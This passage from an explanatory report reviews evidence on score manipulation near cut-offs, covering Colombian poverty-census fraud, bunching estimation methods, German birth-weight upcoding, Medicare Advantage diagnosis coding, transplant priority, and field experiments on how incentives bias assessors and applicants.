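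Some of the cheating was clearly organised, not just the work of neighbours copying each other or a few lenient interviewers. Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people whose families had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person.

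The break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the last mayoral race had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before the next election. It was smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers. This suggests that mayors or their parties were trading eligibility for votes, although the election finding comes from only 132 observations and doesn't identify anyone. Camacho and Conover don't rule out that families and interviewers also cheated. But in the clearest cases, whoever ran the local data entry controlled the outcome. Neither the national planning agency, which had designed the census, nor the interviewers, who had met the families, needed to be involved.

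By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. That equals a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. Camacho and Conover say that whether this did harm depends on how well the formula identified the poor. If it worked well, the money went to the wrong people, but if those with lowered scores were really in need, the cheating made up for a bad formula.

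### How to estimate bunching

Usually no secret log of earlier attempts exists, so researchers have only the final scores and must estimate what those scores would have looked like without the cut-off. Economists developed the standard method for this in work on taxes. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) traces the method to papers by Saez in 2010, Chetty and colleagues in 2011, and Kleven and Waseem in 2013.

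The researcher first counts the cases at each score and sets aside a window around the cut-off, where people may have moved. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the cases outside the window and extends it across the gap. This curve is the counterfactual, an estimate of how many cases each score would have had if nobody had cared about the cut-off. The excess is the number of actual cases on the favourable side minus the number the curve predicts. Dividing the excess by the height of the curve gives a measure, often called *b*, that can be compared across large and small datasets.

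In the earlier example, every assessor will stretch a score by up to 10 points, so the file lists 110 clients at the cut-off of 60 and none from 50 to 59. The curve outside the window is flat at ten clients per point, so the excess at 60 is 100 clients and *b* = 100/10 = 10, which is exactly how far the assessors will stretch a score. The hole below the cut-off is also 100 clients, as it should be if assessors have only moved clients from below the cut-off up to it.

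But suppose half the assessors are honest. Only 50 clients move, so the file has 60 clients at the cut-off, and *b* falls to 5. We would get the same spike if all the assessors shaded scores, but by at most 5 points. We can tell the two cases apart by the shape of the hole, because half the clients are missing from 50 to 59 in the first case and all of them are missing from 55 to 59 in the second. In real data, with assessors of many kinds, the hole is often too blurred for this to work well.

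The excess can also include cases that are there only because people like round numbers. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), on public purchasing in Colombia, gets round this problem because the contract values at which the purchasing rules change depend on the buyer's budget and rise every year with the minimum wage. At the cut-off for small purchases, *b* averages 32.4 when the paper uses a public body's own limit and −0.9 when it uses the limits for bodies in other budget bands. If the paper puts the cut-off where it was a year earlier, the estimate is −1.3. The spikes at round numbers stay where they are while the spike at the limit moves, much as the extra trials did when the European bank changed its cut-off. (A buyer who trims a contract to fit under the limit may still record its value accurately, so this isn't necessarily gaming in the sense used here.)

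*Bunching and Learning in Targeting Poverty* finds that 1–2% of Vietnam's population bunched at the income limit early in each phase of a national anti-poverty programme, and that this share fell by 60–100% towards the end of the phase. A researcher with data from only one year could conclude that cheating was common or that there was hardly any, depending on the year.

### What a smooth curve can hide

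The method only detects distortion that piles up near a cut-off. The 45,000 people who all scored 31 were 16 points below SISBEN's cut-off of 47, and Camacho and Conover found them by comparing answers. Someone inventing a whole questionnaire has no reason to stop at 47, while an assessor who minds lying will stop as soon as the client qualifies. So the method may be better at detecting small lies told reluctantly than large ones told without shame. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) explicitly assumes that all the bunching lies within 10,000 units of each threshold, and checks that the fitted spike has faded to almost nothing at the edges of that window. This is a sensible check on the spike, but it doesn't rule out false entries further away.

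Some distortions have nothing to do with a cut-off. *Temperature-Induced Bias in Energy Performance Certification* (Talavera, Tian and Zhang) examined more than 17 million energy certificates for homes in England and Wales and found that assessors gave higher scores on freezing days, by 1.36 points when it was colder than −5°C. Assessors don't do this for gain, and it would shift scores everywhere on the scale. Distortions can also run in opposite directions. *Strategic Coding in the Assessment of Long-Term Care Needs* (Roy, 2025) compared French nursing homes, which earn more from residents with greater disabilities, with community assessors, who try to keep disability payments down. The nursing homes rated their patients as more disabled, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each side without knowing the patients' true needs.

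Even a clear spike doesn't show the motive, since kindness and greed can produce the same histogram. *Discountinuous System of Allowances* (2020) finds a spike in Spanish assessments for long-term care, where the health professionals who adjusted the scores gained no money from it. The paper calls them "prosocial". A similar pattern in French energy certificates probably has a commercial cause. Home sellers choose and pay the certifiers, and Civel, Creti and colleagues (2025) found that manipulation was more likely where certifiers faced more competition. In both studies, information about pay and competition made it possible to guess the motive.

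Perhaps the most awkward problem is that the entries at the cut-off may be true. Irish energy certificates bunch just on the better side of the label boundaries. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling* (Hyland, Alberini and Lyons, 2016) interprets this as a sign of assessors being lenient in borderline cases. *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values* (Collins and Curtis, 2018) compares certificates from before and after energy-saving work on the same kind of homes, and finds bunching only afterwards and no evidence of wrongdoing by assessors. Many of the homes in the spike had low-energy lights, a cheap way to gain the last few points. The owners may have done just enough work to reach the next label. LSE's *UK home buyers are overpaying for properties with higher energy efficiency rating* reports that some British sellers whose homes fall just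 short of a higher band make real improvements before putting them on the market.

The Irish dispute shows the value of a "before" measurement. Collins and Curtis had the earlier certificates, and Berg and colleagues had the first trials and the later defaults. With only the final scores, neither team could have distinguished false entries from corrections or real improvements to a house.

The absence of a spike is just as hard to interpret. For the second SISBEN census, which began in 2003, the Colombian government wrote a new formula and kept it secret. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) uses SISBEN scores from a later student aid programme as a test case because earlier researchers had found no break in them at the cut-off. Secrecy may have helped prevent manipulation, but Camacho and Conover cite a study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation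 by individuals in the second census. People who shade their answers without knowing the cut-off leave no spike.

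## Clinical records: birth weights, diagnoses and transplant listings

Irish energy certificates are hard to interpret because an owner can do just enough work on a house to reach the next label. Nobody can adjust a newborn's weight this way, so if hospital records list far more babies at 1,490 grams than at 1,510, someone has almost certainly written down the wrong number.

### Birth weights in German hospitals

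Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, looked for such patterns in German records of about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. Until 2003, hospitals received a daily rate for looking after newborns. The system that replaced this paid a flat sum per baby, which depended partly on birth weight and changed abruptly at eight cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Average payment just below (2010) | Average payment just above (2010) | Difference | Estimated babies moved below the cut-off, 2003–2010 |
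|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 g | €80,083 | €79,620 | €463 | 250 |
| 750 g | €79,620 | €63,540 | €16,080 | 665 |
| 875 g | €63,540 | €45,985 | €17,555 | 114 |
| 1,000 g | €45,985 | €34,075 | €11,910 | 1,941 |
| 1,250 g | €34,075 | €27,205 | €6,870 | 1,160 |
| 1,500 g | €27,205 | €13,848 | €13,357 | 3,908 |
| 2,000 g | €13,848 | €4,080 | €9,768 | 3,051 |
| 2,500 g | €4,080 | €1,108 | €2,972 | 1,044 |

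The payments are for babies who survived and had no significant operations. The assessor is the doctor or midwife who reads the scale. An auditor can't check the reading by weighing the baby later, because newborns lose about 10% of their weight in the first few days.

In 2008, German hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519 grams. Rounding to 1,500 can't explain this, because it would put babies in the higher band. The pattern grew much stronger after the payment system changed. Jürges and Köberlein found no similar change at 700, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,700 grams, where the payment stays the same. Nor did they find one among stillborn babies, for whom the hospital receives no payment for newborn care.

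Money may not be the only motive. A smaller surplus of babies just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams existed before 2003. Doctors use these weights to define "extremely low" and "very low" birth weight. A hospital that moved a few heavier babies into those groups could report more cases and better survival.

Jürges and Köberlein estimate that hospitals moved the recorded weights of 12,133 babies below a cut-off between 2003 and 2010 and gained €114 million. They counted the extra babies recorded within 30 grams below a cut-off. Using 10 grams instead would give about 7,000 babies, and 50 grams about 15,000. The yearly number rose from 562 in 2003, when hospitals could still choose whether to join the new system, to 2,012 in 2010, or about 4% of all births under 2,500 grams.

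### Which babies the staff moved

Staff moved only 114 babies across the 875-gram cut-off, compared with 3,908 at 1,500 grams, even though crossing 875 grams brings the largest financial gain. Fewer than half as many babies are born near 875 grams as near 1,500, but that is not nearly enough to explain the difference. Jürges and Köberlein suspect that 875 is hard to remember.

At the five cut-offs from 1,000 grams upwards, the share of babies moved was over 5 percentage points higher for each additional €1,000 at stake. This estimate mostly reflects differences between cut-offs, which may also differ in other ways. When the gain at the same cut-off changed from year to year, the share changed by only 1 to 2 percentage points per €1,000, and the result was only marginally significant.

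The distortion appears to have been greater in hospitals that stood to gain from it. Small maternity clinics don't receive the higher payment for very light babies because they transfer them to specialised centres. When a specialist in newborn care was present before the birth, which suggests a specialised centre, the estimated share of babies with shifted recorded weights was 25 percentage points higher.

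The babies' health also mattered. Babies recorded just above most of the cut-offs had spent longer in the womb than expected for their weight, at some cut-offs by two to four days. So staff seem to have picked out the less mature babies, who usually need a longer and more expensive stay. A hospital that only wanted more revenue would have no reason to do this, since it had to pay for the care of every baby it had already admitted. Jürges and Köberlein argue that doctors and midwives find it easier to falsify a weight if they can tell themselves that the money covers a real cost.

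But staff were less likely to lower the recorded weights of the sickest babies. Jürges and Köberlein found that babies with a critically low score on a standard check five minutes after birth were less likely to have a recorded weight just below a cut-off. Of the babies with these low scores, 56% died within a week, compared with 0.3% of the others. If a baby dies within four days, the hospital receives the same €3,037 whatever the weight, so a false entry brings in no extra money. The choice of which babies' weights to lower therefore fits a mixture of sympathy for expensive cases and attention to revenue.

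Hospitals don't seem to have used the extra money to give better care to the babies whose recorded weights somebody had lowered. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann examined hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that a weight below a payment cut-off didn't change the quantity or quality of care. The hospitals may have spent the money on something else useful, such as more nurses for the whole ward.

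### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Bunching is less useful with diagnosis codes in the United States, where each extra code usually just increases the payment. Medicare is the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of eligible members now get their benefits through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a monthly payment for each member. The payment rises with the member's risk score, which the government calculates from facts such as age and sex and from the diagnoses the insurer submits.

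MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. The insurer received $6,726 a year based on his age and sex, plus $1,284 for a diagnosis of diabetes without complications. If a doctor also recorded vascular disease, the insurer received another $3,620, which raised the total from $8,010 to $11,630. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors for the procedures they carry out, so they have little financial reason to record every condition.

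Doctors make the diagnoses, but insurers can do a lot to influence which ones reach the government. Some insurers send doctors a form listing conditions a patient might have and pay them for completing it. Insurers also arrange health risk assessments, often at the patient's home, and chart reviews, in which staff search old medical notes for diagnoses missing from the doctor's bill. MedPAC found that chart reviews turned up 33.2 million conditions in 2022. For 9 million of these, no other record showed that a doctor or hospital had dealt with the condition that year. Diagnoses found only in chart reviews brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023, and adding those found only in health risk assessments brings the total to about $34 billion.

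Insurers and other companies paid by risk score also buy medical practices. A working paper by Meyers and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices. The patients' risk scores were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five, but they didn't use more care, and their prescriptions didn't suggest that they had become sicker. The doctor in such a practice keeps the formal authority to diagnose, while the owner gains much of the real authority over what goes into the payment formula.

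### Comparing the same people under two systems

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) compares average scores for whole counties over time, because sicker or healthier people may prefer private plans, which would distort a direct comparison with traditional Medicare. When people switch to private plans, the average health of everyone in the county stays the same. If the county's average score rises, the private plans are probably recording the same people as sicker.

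Suppose the average score in a county would be 1.00 if everyone had traditional Medicare, and private plans score each member 10% higher. With 20% of people in private plans, the county's average is 1.02, and with 40% it is 1.04. A researcher who sees only these averages can divide the rise of 0.02 by the 0.20 increase in the private share to get the 10%. This assumes that the county's residents didn't become sicker while the private plans were growing.

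Geruso and Layton found that members of private plans had scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. According to UT Austin's description of the working paper (2015), the difference depended on the type of plan and was highest for insurers owned by physicians. This makes sense because these insurers have the most influence over the person who enters the diagnosis.

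The newest official estimates use a simpler method. MedPAC compares people who match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution, and assumes that they are equally sick on average. By this method, scores in private plans were 17% too high in 2023 and 14% too high in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. The law requires the government to deduct at least 5.9% from these scores, but they would still be about 4% too high in 2026, and that excess would cost an extra $22 billion.

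Insurers dispute these numbers. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the Medicare agency that puts the difference at only 1.5–2%. MedPAC has also revised its own estimates. In 2025 it put that year's difference at 16%, and a year later it lowered this to 12%, mainly because of new data. But several independent studies using other methods have found large differences. MedPAC lists estimates of 8.4% for 2014 (Curto and colleagues), 17.4% for 2021 (Kronick and colleagues) and 18.6% for 2021 (Jacobs and Layton). It would be surprising if all of these methods were wrong by so much in the same direction.

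Like the higher cut-off in the care example, the 5.9% deduction applies even to insurers that don't inflate their scores. About half of insurers, with 16% of members, recorded so few extra diagnoses in 2024 that the deduction left them worse off. Among the ten largest insurers, scores ranged from about 8% below those in traditional Medicare to about 20% above. The government is allowed to deduct more than the minimum but has never done so, and a larger deduction would hurt insurers that record few extra diagnoses even more.

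### Missed sickness or false diagnoses?

A score can be higher without anyone having lied. Insurers can reasonably argue that they record real illnesses that traditional Medicare misses, and MedPAC agrees that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out many diagnoses. But even an accurate diagnosis can lead to an overpayment, because the government calculates the weights from traditional Medicare's incomplete records.

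Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare cost $5,000 each a year, and the 20 who have diabetes cost another $2,000 each. Doctors record diabetes for only 10 of the 20. The other 90 people, 10 of whom have unrecorded diabetes, cost $5,222 on average. A payment model based on these records sets the basic payment at $5,222 and the extra payment for diabetes at $1,778. Now suppose an identical group joins a private plan that correctly records all 20 cases. The plan receives 100 × $5,222 + 20 × $1,778, or about $557,800, for people who cost $540,000. It makes no false entries but is overpaid by about 3%, because the basic payment already includes some of the cost of diabetes.

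So Geruso and Layton's design can show that private plans score the same people higher, but not how many of the extra diagnoses are false. The government's audits come closer to measuring that, because they check whether the medical record supports each diagnosis. They can catch an insurer that made up a diagnosis when submitting its data, but not a false entry in the medical record itself. A German auditor would have the same problem, because the weight on the hospital's bill would match the false weight in the baby's notes.

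Laboratory tests don't depend on what the doctor wrote. MedPAC describes a 2025 study in which Oseran and colleagues used such tests and medical records to compare members of private plans with people in traditional Medicare. After adjustment for age and sex, the private-plan members had more diabetes but no more obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol or chronic kidney disease. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that insurers' payment data listed obesity 96% more often, and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often, than the data for traditional Medicare.

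This makes it unlikely that private plans simply have more obese members. But insurers could still be right that traditional Medicare leaves out half the cases. To find out, a researcher would need to link each person's diagnoses to their own test results. If many people with a recorded diagnosis have normal results, the private plans are recording conditions that aren't there. Traditional Medicare may also be missing real illness, which would be the case if many people without the diagnosis had abnormal results.

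If doctors who joined corporate practices were discovering illnesses that others had missed, we'd expect at least some of their patients to get a new prescription or more appointments. Meyers and colleagues found no sign of this, which counts against the idea that most of the extra diagnoses were useful discoveries. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some conditions need no treatment beyond what the patient already gets.

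Washington Monthly (2026) recounts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found 66,000 patients recorded as having diabetic cataracts even though they had already had cataract surgery. This is strong evidence of wrong entries, but not of gaming, because software or a careless reviewer could have copied an old diagnosis.

### New rules and new audits

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which sets the formula, has tried to make it less sensitive to the diagnoses that insurers inflate most. For instance, it removed angina, which MedPAC had found far more often in private plans' data. It also gave the three levels of diabetes the same weight, because private plans had recorded fewer simple cases and many more with complications than traditional Medicare had. The agency phased in the new formula from 2024 to 2026. MedPAC estimates that if the new formula had applied in full in 2024,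 scores would have been about 9% too high, compared with 18% under the old one. But insurers have had little time to adapt, and MedPAC's projection for 2026 doesn't explicitly account for them doing so.

For 2027, CMS will stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which the insurer hasn't connected to a record of medical care, except for people who switch insurers. Healthcare Dive reported an official estimate that the original proposal would save more than $7 billion in 2027. *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* (Becker's) reports that the agency did not go ahead with a further revision of the formula and kept the 5.9% deduction. Overall, payments to private plans will rise by more than $13 billion (AHA, 2026).

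Audits have so far recovered little. The agency recovered $13.7 million from audits of 37 contracts for 2007, because it reclaimed money only for the members whose records it had checked. A 2023 rule would have let it apply the sample's error rate to a much larger group, but MedPAC reports that a federal court struck down the rule in September 2025, after the insurer Humana sued. The agency has appealed. In November 2026 it also proposed new audit rules, which it expects to recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

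Other federal bodies have pursued individual insurers. In *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports on audits of two plans that together were overpaid almost $180 million over two years. In January 2026, the non-profit health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that it had added about half a million diagnoses to patients' charts between 2009 and 2018. Kaiser didn't admit wrongdoing, according to KFF Health News.

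### AI that finds diagnoses and drafts notes

MedPAC cites material from 2020 suggesting that some insurers and their contractors used AI to pick out the charts for review that were most likely to bring in more money. If the software looks only for missing diagnoses, and nobody searches equally hard for false ones, the total number of diagnoses will rise even if every addition is correct. Several lawsuits accuse insurers of reviewing charts in this one-sided way.

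AI note-writing tools are used earlier, when the doctor first makes the record. They draft notes from the audio of a consultation, and some also suggest diagnosis codes. A patient might mention an old kidney problem that a busy doctor would not have typed in. If the tool includes it and the doctor signs the draft, the insurer may be able to submit another diagnosis. The patient may still have the problem, or it may have cleared up years ago, so the accuracy of the record depends heavily on whether the doctor checks.

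Official figures can't yet show how much these tools raise payments. Each year's risk scores are based on the previous year's diagnoses, so MedPAC's latest measured figure, for 2024, reflects consultations in 2023, when few doctors had such a tool. Later figures might not show the effect either, because MedPAC measures the difference between private plans and traditional Medicare, which wouldn't change if the tools increased recorded diagnoses equally in both. A better test would follow the same doctors before and after they start using a tool, compare them with colleagues who don't have it yet, and check the additional diagnoses against patients' test results.

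### Changing the treatment instead of the record

The German payment rules also contain a cut-off that staff can cross by treating the baby differently. A hospital can receive about €20,000 more if a baby weighing between 1,500 and 1,999 grams, with significant complications, spends 121 hours on a ventilator instead of 120. The record would be accurate, but nobody can check afterwards whether the baby needed the extra hour. Longer ventilation also increases the risk of a serious infection. Jürges and Köberlein couldn't measure whether hospitals extended ventilation to get the higher payment.

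They also considered basing payments on the length of the pregnancy, which is harder to falsify than birth weight because doctors record the dates months before the birth. But if one more day of pregnancy meant a much lower payment, a hospital would have a reason not to stop an early labour, which would be worse for the baby than a false number on a chart. When an input becomes harder to falsify, people who want a certain result may change the facts instead.

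Transplant lists offer examples of both. In Germany, priority for a liver depends largely on the MELD score, which estimates from three blood tests how likely a patient is to die soon. The original formula is:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Dialysis removes creatinine, which would make a patient look healthier, so the rules treat anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week as having a creatinine level of 4, the highest the formula allows. For a patient whose actual level is 1, this adds 9.57 × ln(4), or about 13 points, on a scale from 6 to 40. A single false dialysis entry can therefore move a patient ahead of many others.

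In 2012, the public learned that the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that patients hadn't received, and auditors later found false reports at other German centres. This was gaming in the strict sense. Unlike a birth weight, dialysis normally produces other records, such as treatment logs and bills, so auditors could check the reports against them. Prosecutors charged the surgeon at the centre of the Göttingen case with attempted manslaughter, on the ground that patients further down the list might have died. But a court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. By then, Germany had made falsifying such reports a specific crime.

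In the United States, doctors can raise a patient's priority for a heart transplant without entering false data, by changing the patient's treatment. In October 2018, the country replaced its three priority levels for adults with six, which depend heavily on the treatment a patient is receiving. A patient with a balloon pump, a device that doctors thread into the main artery to help the heart, could qualify for the second-highest level, while a patient on intravenous drugs alone usually ranked lower. After the change, doctors used balloon pumps much more often in patients waiting for a heart.

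A doctor who reports a balloon pump is telling the truth, so this isn't gaming as defined here, even if the doctor chose the pump to raise the patient's priority on the list. The patient may well benefit, since a new heart could save their life. But the pump can cause bleeding, a stroke or leg damage, and someone else has to wait longer. Some of the increase may also have sound medical reasons. For instance, a device suitable only for short-term use makes more sense if a higher level brings a heart within days.

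An audit of the records can't separate these motives, because the patient did receive the pump. Researchers could compare patients who received pumps before and after October 2018. If the later group had stronger hearts and better blood pressure when the pumps were inserted, then doctors had lowered their threshold for using them. Patients with equally severe heart failure who can't have a transplant would be a useful comparison group, since a pump gives them no priority. If pump use rose only among patients on the list, the new rule would be the likely cause.

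Doctors also began to ask for exceptions more often. The doctor argues that a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for a level needs a heart just as urgently as those who do, and a review board considers the request. This lets doctors report facts that the criteria leave out, much as the Swiss loan officers could use their knowledge of a business. But requests don't increase the number of hearts, so if most hospitals ask for exceptions, a doctor who doesn't ask leaves their own patients further back in the queue.

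## Experiments on what makes assessors and applicants distort answers

Each bank rating, birth weight or transplant listing in the records comes from someone working under one set of incentives. Experimenters can instead give identical cases to different people and vary only what those people stand to gain.

### The same offenders, scored for two sides

Some American states can keep a sex offender locked up after his prison sentence if a court decides that he is still dangerous. Both sides may hire psychologists or psychiatrists, who often score the offender on standard risk instruments. If the prosecution's expert reports a higher score than the defence's, that may simply be because the lawyers picked experts known to be strict or lenient.

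Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out this explanation by assigning experts to sides. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers had offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop in exchange for the consultation. Each expert scored four offenders from real cases on two instruments.

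Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which would mean that about 80% of the prosecution's experts gave scores above the defence experts' average.

The gap was much wider on the Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R), where the expert has to judge, for example, whether an offender is "glib" or "superficially charming". The other instrument, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. According to a blog report, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), the difference on the Static-99R was statistically significant in only one of the four cases, and the researchers discarded the data of four participants who saw through the deception.

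The shading model predicts this difference, because the opposing expert can check a man's convictions against the record but can't look up whether he is glib. Much of the gap probably comes from slanted judgement rather than deliberate gaming, though we can't tell from the scores what the experts believed. A follow-up could reward the same experts for matching a neutral panel's score. If their scores moved back towards the middle, they probably knew that their original scores were slanted.

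### Bank staff under different pay schemes

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) asked experienced loan officers to assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Some schemes rewarded officers for approving loans, whether or not the borrower repaid, while others tied the reward to how the loan turned out. In the 2013 version of the paper, officers rewarded for approvals rated the same loans as significantly less risky than officers rewarded for loan outcomes did.

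At the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied, every officer had the same pay scheme. In this experiment, the files were the same but the pay differed, so pay is the likely cause.

Strong rewards for good lending also made officers put more effort into screening and make more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when the reward came later or when officers couldn't lose money on a bad loan, and both are normal features of bankers' pay. Officers' response to money didn't depend on how optimistic, overconfident or risk-averse they were, so a bank probably couldn't solve the problem by hiring people with different temperaments.

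Officers may have given gentler ratings because they saw warning signs and played them down, or because they never looked for any, since finding one would only have cost them a bonus. Tying pay to repayment discourages both. But a bank learns fairly soon which customers repay, while a council that gives someone help at home has no similar way to learn whether its assessment was right.

### Televisions that vanished from the survey

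In Indonesia, government interviewers periodically go door to door and record the housing and possessions of poorer households. A secret formula turns the answers into an estimate of income, and that estimate determines who can receive benefits. A village newspaper told its readers that the statistics agency was "only doing the data collection" and that other agencies would choose the recipients.

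Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, added questions to the 2015 census, which covered 25 million households. For each of the 34 provinces, they randomly chose whether interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and whether they asked about mobile-phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. The formula never used these answers, but households had no way of knowing that.

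About six months later, a separate national survey asked almost 300,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had included the television question, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a television. Since 11% of households owned one, this was a fall of about 15%. A year later the difference had disappeared.

Banerjee and colleagues used retailers' data to check whether people had got rid of their televisions or just stopped reporting them. Sales would have had to drop by 61% to explain the survey result, but they could rule out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the change was therefore in what people reported.

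Reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards didn't change. An interviewer can see the rooms and toilet in a house, but a household can hide a television. SIM cards are even easier to hide, but most families had at least one, so owning one was a weak sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that, if the formula had included these items, denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Households seem to have guessed roughly which answer would matter most, even though the formula was secret.

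The result is somewhat uncertain. The census reached only about 40% of households, generally the poorer ones, so word must have spread for reports to fall this much across the whole population. Without the statistical adjustments for earlier differences between districts, the result is also no longer significant after correction for testing four items at once.

### A scoring rule that expects people to respond

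In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a remedy with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders often base loan sizes on how applicants use their phones. The researchers weren't allowed to make loans, so they built an app that paid people according to traits, such as income or intelligence, that it predicted from their phone use.

The researchers first recorded how participants used their phones when they had no reason to change their behaviour, and asked about their income and other traits. They then paid randomly chosen participants for one behaviour at a time. One person might get 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, while another lost money for each one. The responses showed that sending more texts was easy, making more calls was harder, and receiving more calls was harder still.

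To turn these responses into a prediction, suppose a rule pays *β* cents for each extra unit of some behaviour, and *c* measures how hard that behaviour is to change. A person who changes it by *d* units gains

*β* × *d* − ½ × *c* × *d*²

and does best by choosing *d* = *β*/*c*. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because people who sent fewer texts tended to earn more. With *c* = 0.035, a typical participant who knew this should send about 11 fewer texts a week. The same rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but *c* was 0.48, so the participant should make only about one extra call.

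If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the rule-setter could correct for it by changing the basic payment, just as the council could raise its cut-off if all its assessors exaggerated by the same amount. But participants near the top of the range found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those near the bottom, so someone who sent few texts might have a high income or might just be good at gaming the rule.

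The last step was to choose the weights. The standard method is to use the weights that best fit the behaviour recorded before anyone had a reason to change it. The robust method is to predict how people would behave under each candidate set of weights, then use the set that would be most accurate given that behaviour. For income, the robust method cut the deduction per text from 0.395 to 0.107 cents but only slightly reduced the payment per call, to 0.542 cents.

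In the final weeks, the researchers randomly varied the type of rule and whether participants could see it. According to the online appendix (2026), those who could see it got the formula in everyday language, with sliders to calculate their earnings. The table gives the typical gap between the payment people received and the payment their true trait should have earned them, averaged over all the traits tested.

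| Rule | Typical error when secret | Typical error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule raised it by only 9.3%.

However, phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, so paying everyone the average would have been almost as accurate for these traits as using the secret rules. The experiment is better evidence that the method limits the damage from manipulation than that phone use predicts much about a person.

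Participants had to make extra calls to get credit for them, whereas an assessor only has to type a different number. To use this method, a council would have to estimate how much assessors distort each answer. It could show them recorded interviews and vary the weights, but they might distort answers less in a test than in an applicant's home.

### From the experiment to the office

These experiments don't show how common distortion is in ordinary work. Murrie and colleagues found a difference between group averages, which could come from a few experts who strongly favored their side or from many who favored it slightly. They also used only four cases. Experts in court face cross-examination, which should discourage slanted scores, but they may also hope the same lawyer will hire them again.

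The study openly invited the Kenyan participants to earn money by changing their behaviour, and doing so broke no rule. They still did it less than the researchers expected. The model had predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. People may need more than a week to learn how to exploit a rule, or a few dollars may not be worth the effort. A care allowance would give a family a stronger reason to try.

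An agency could estimate how common distortion is by having neutral assessors repeat a random sample of ordinary cases without seeing the first answers. Honest disagreement should make some scores higher and others lower, so if the original scores were consistently higher or consistently lower than the repeats, that would suggest that incentives or sympathies had influenced them.

### Comparing the safeguards

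| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with verifiable answers | Experts' scores diverged less on the Static-99R, and Indonesian households still reported their rooms and toilets | Omissions, such as a debt left off a loan form, and real changes made for the sake of the score |
| A second assessment | Swiss credit officers reversed some inflated ratings | Generous answers to vague questions, and second assessors who share the first one's sympathies |
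| Hidden weights | Kenyan participants who couldn't see the rule often changed the wrong behaviour | Leaks, good guesses and experience |
| A log of every run | The European bank's archive exposed the repeated attempts | Figures that were false from the first entry |
| Rules that allow for manipulation | Publishing a robust rule in Kenya did less harm than publishing a standard one | Wrong estimates of how people will respond |

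Verifiable questions seem the most dependable of these, but they restrict what the form can ask. A visitor can't count pain or confusion, though both matter a lot to someone who needs care. If the council dropped every question that an assessor could stretch, the form might accurately measure something other than the need for care. Björkegren and colleagues found something similar in simulations. The 2023 version of their paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reports that leaving out the most easily changed behaviours sometimes removed so much useful information that the rule became less accurate. The robust method keeps such behaviours but gives them less weight.

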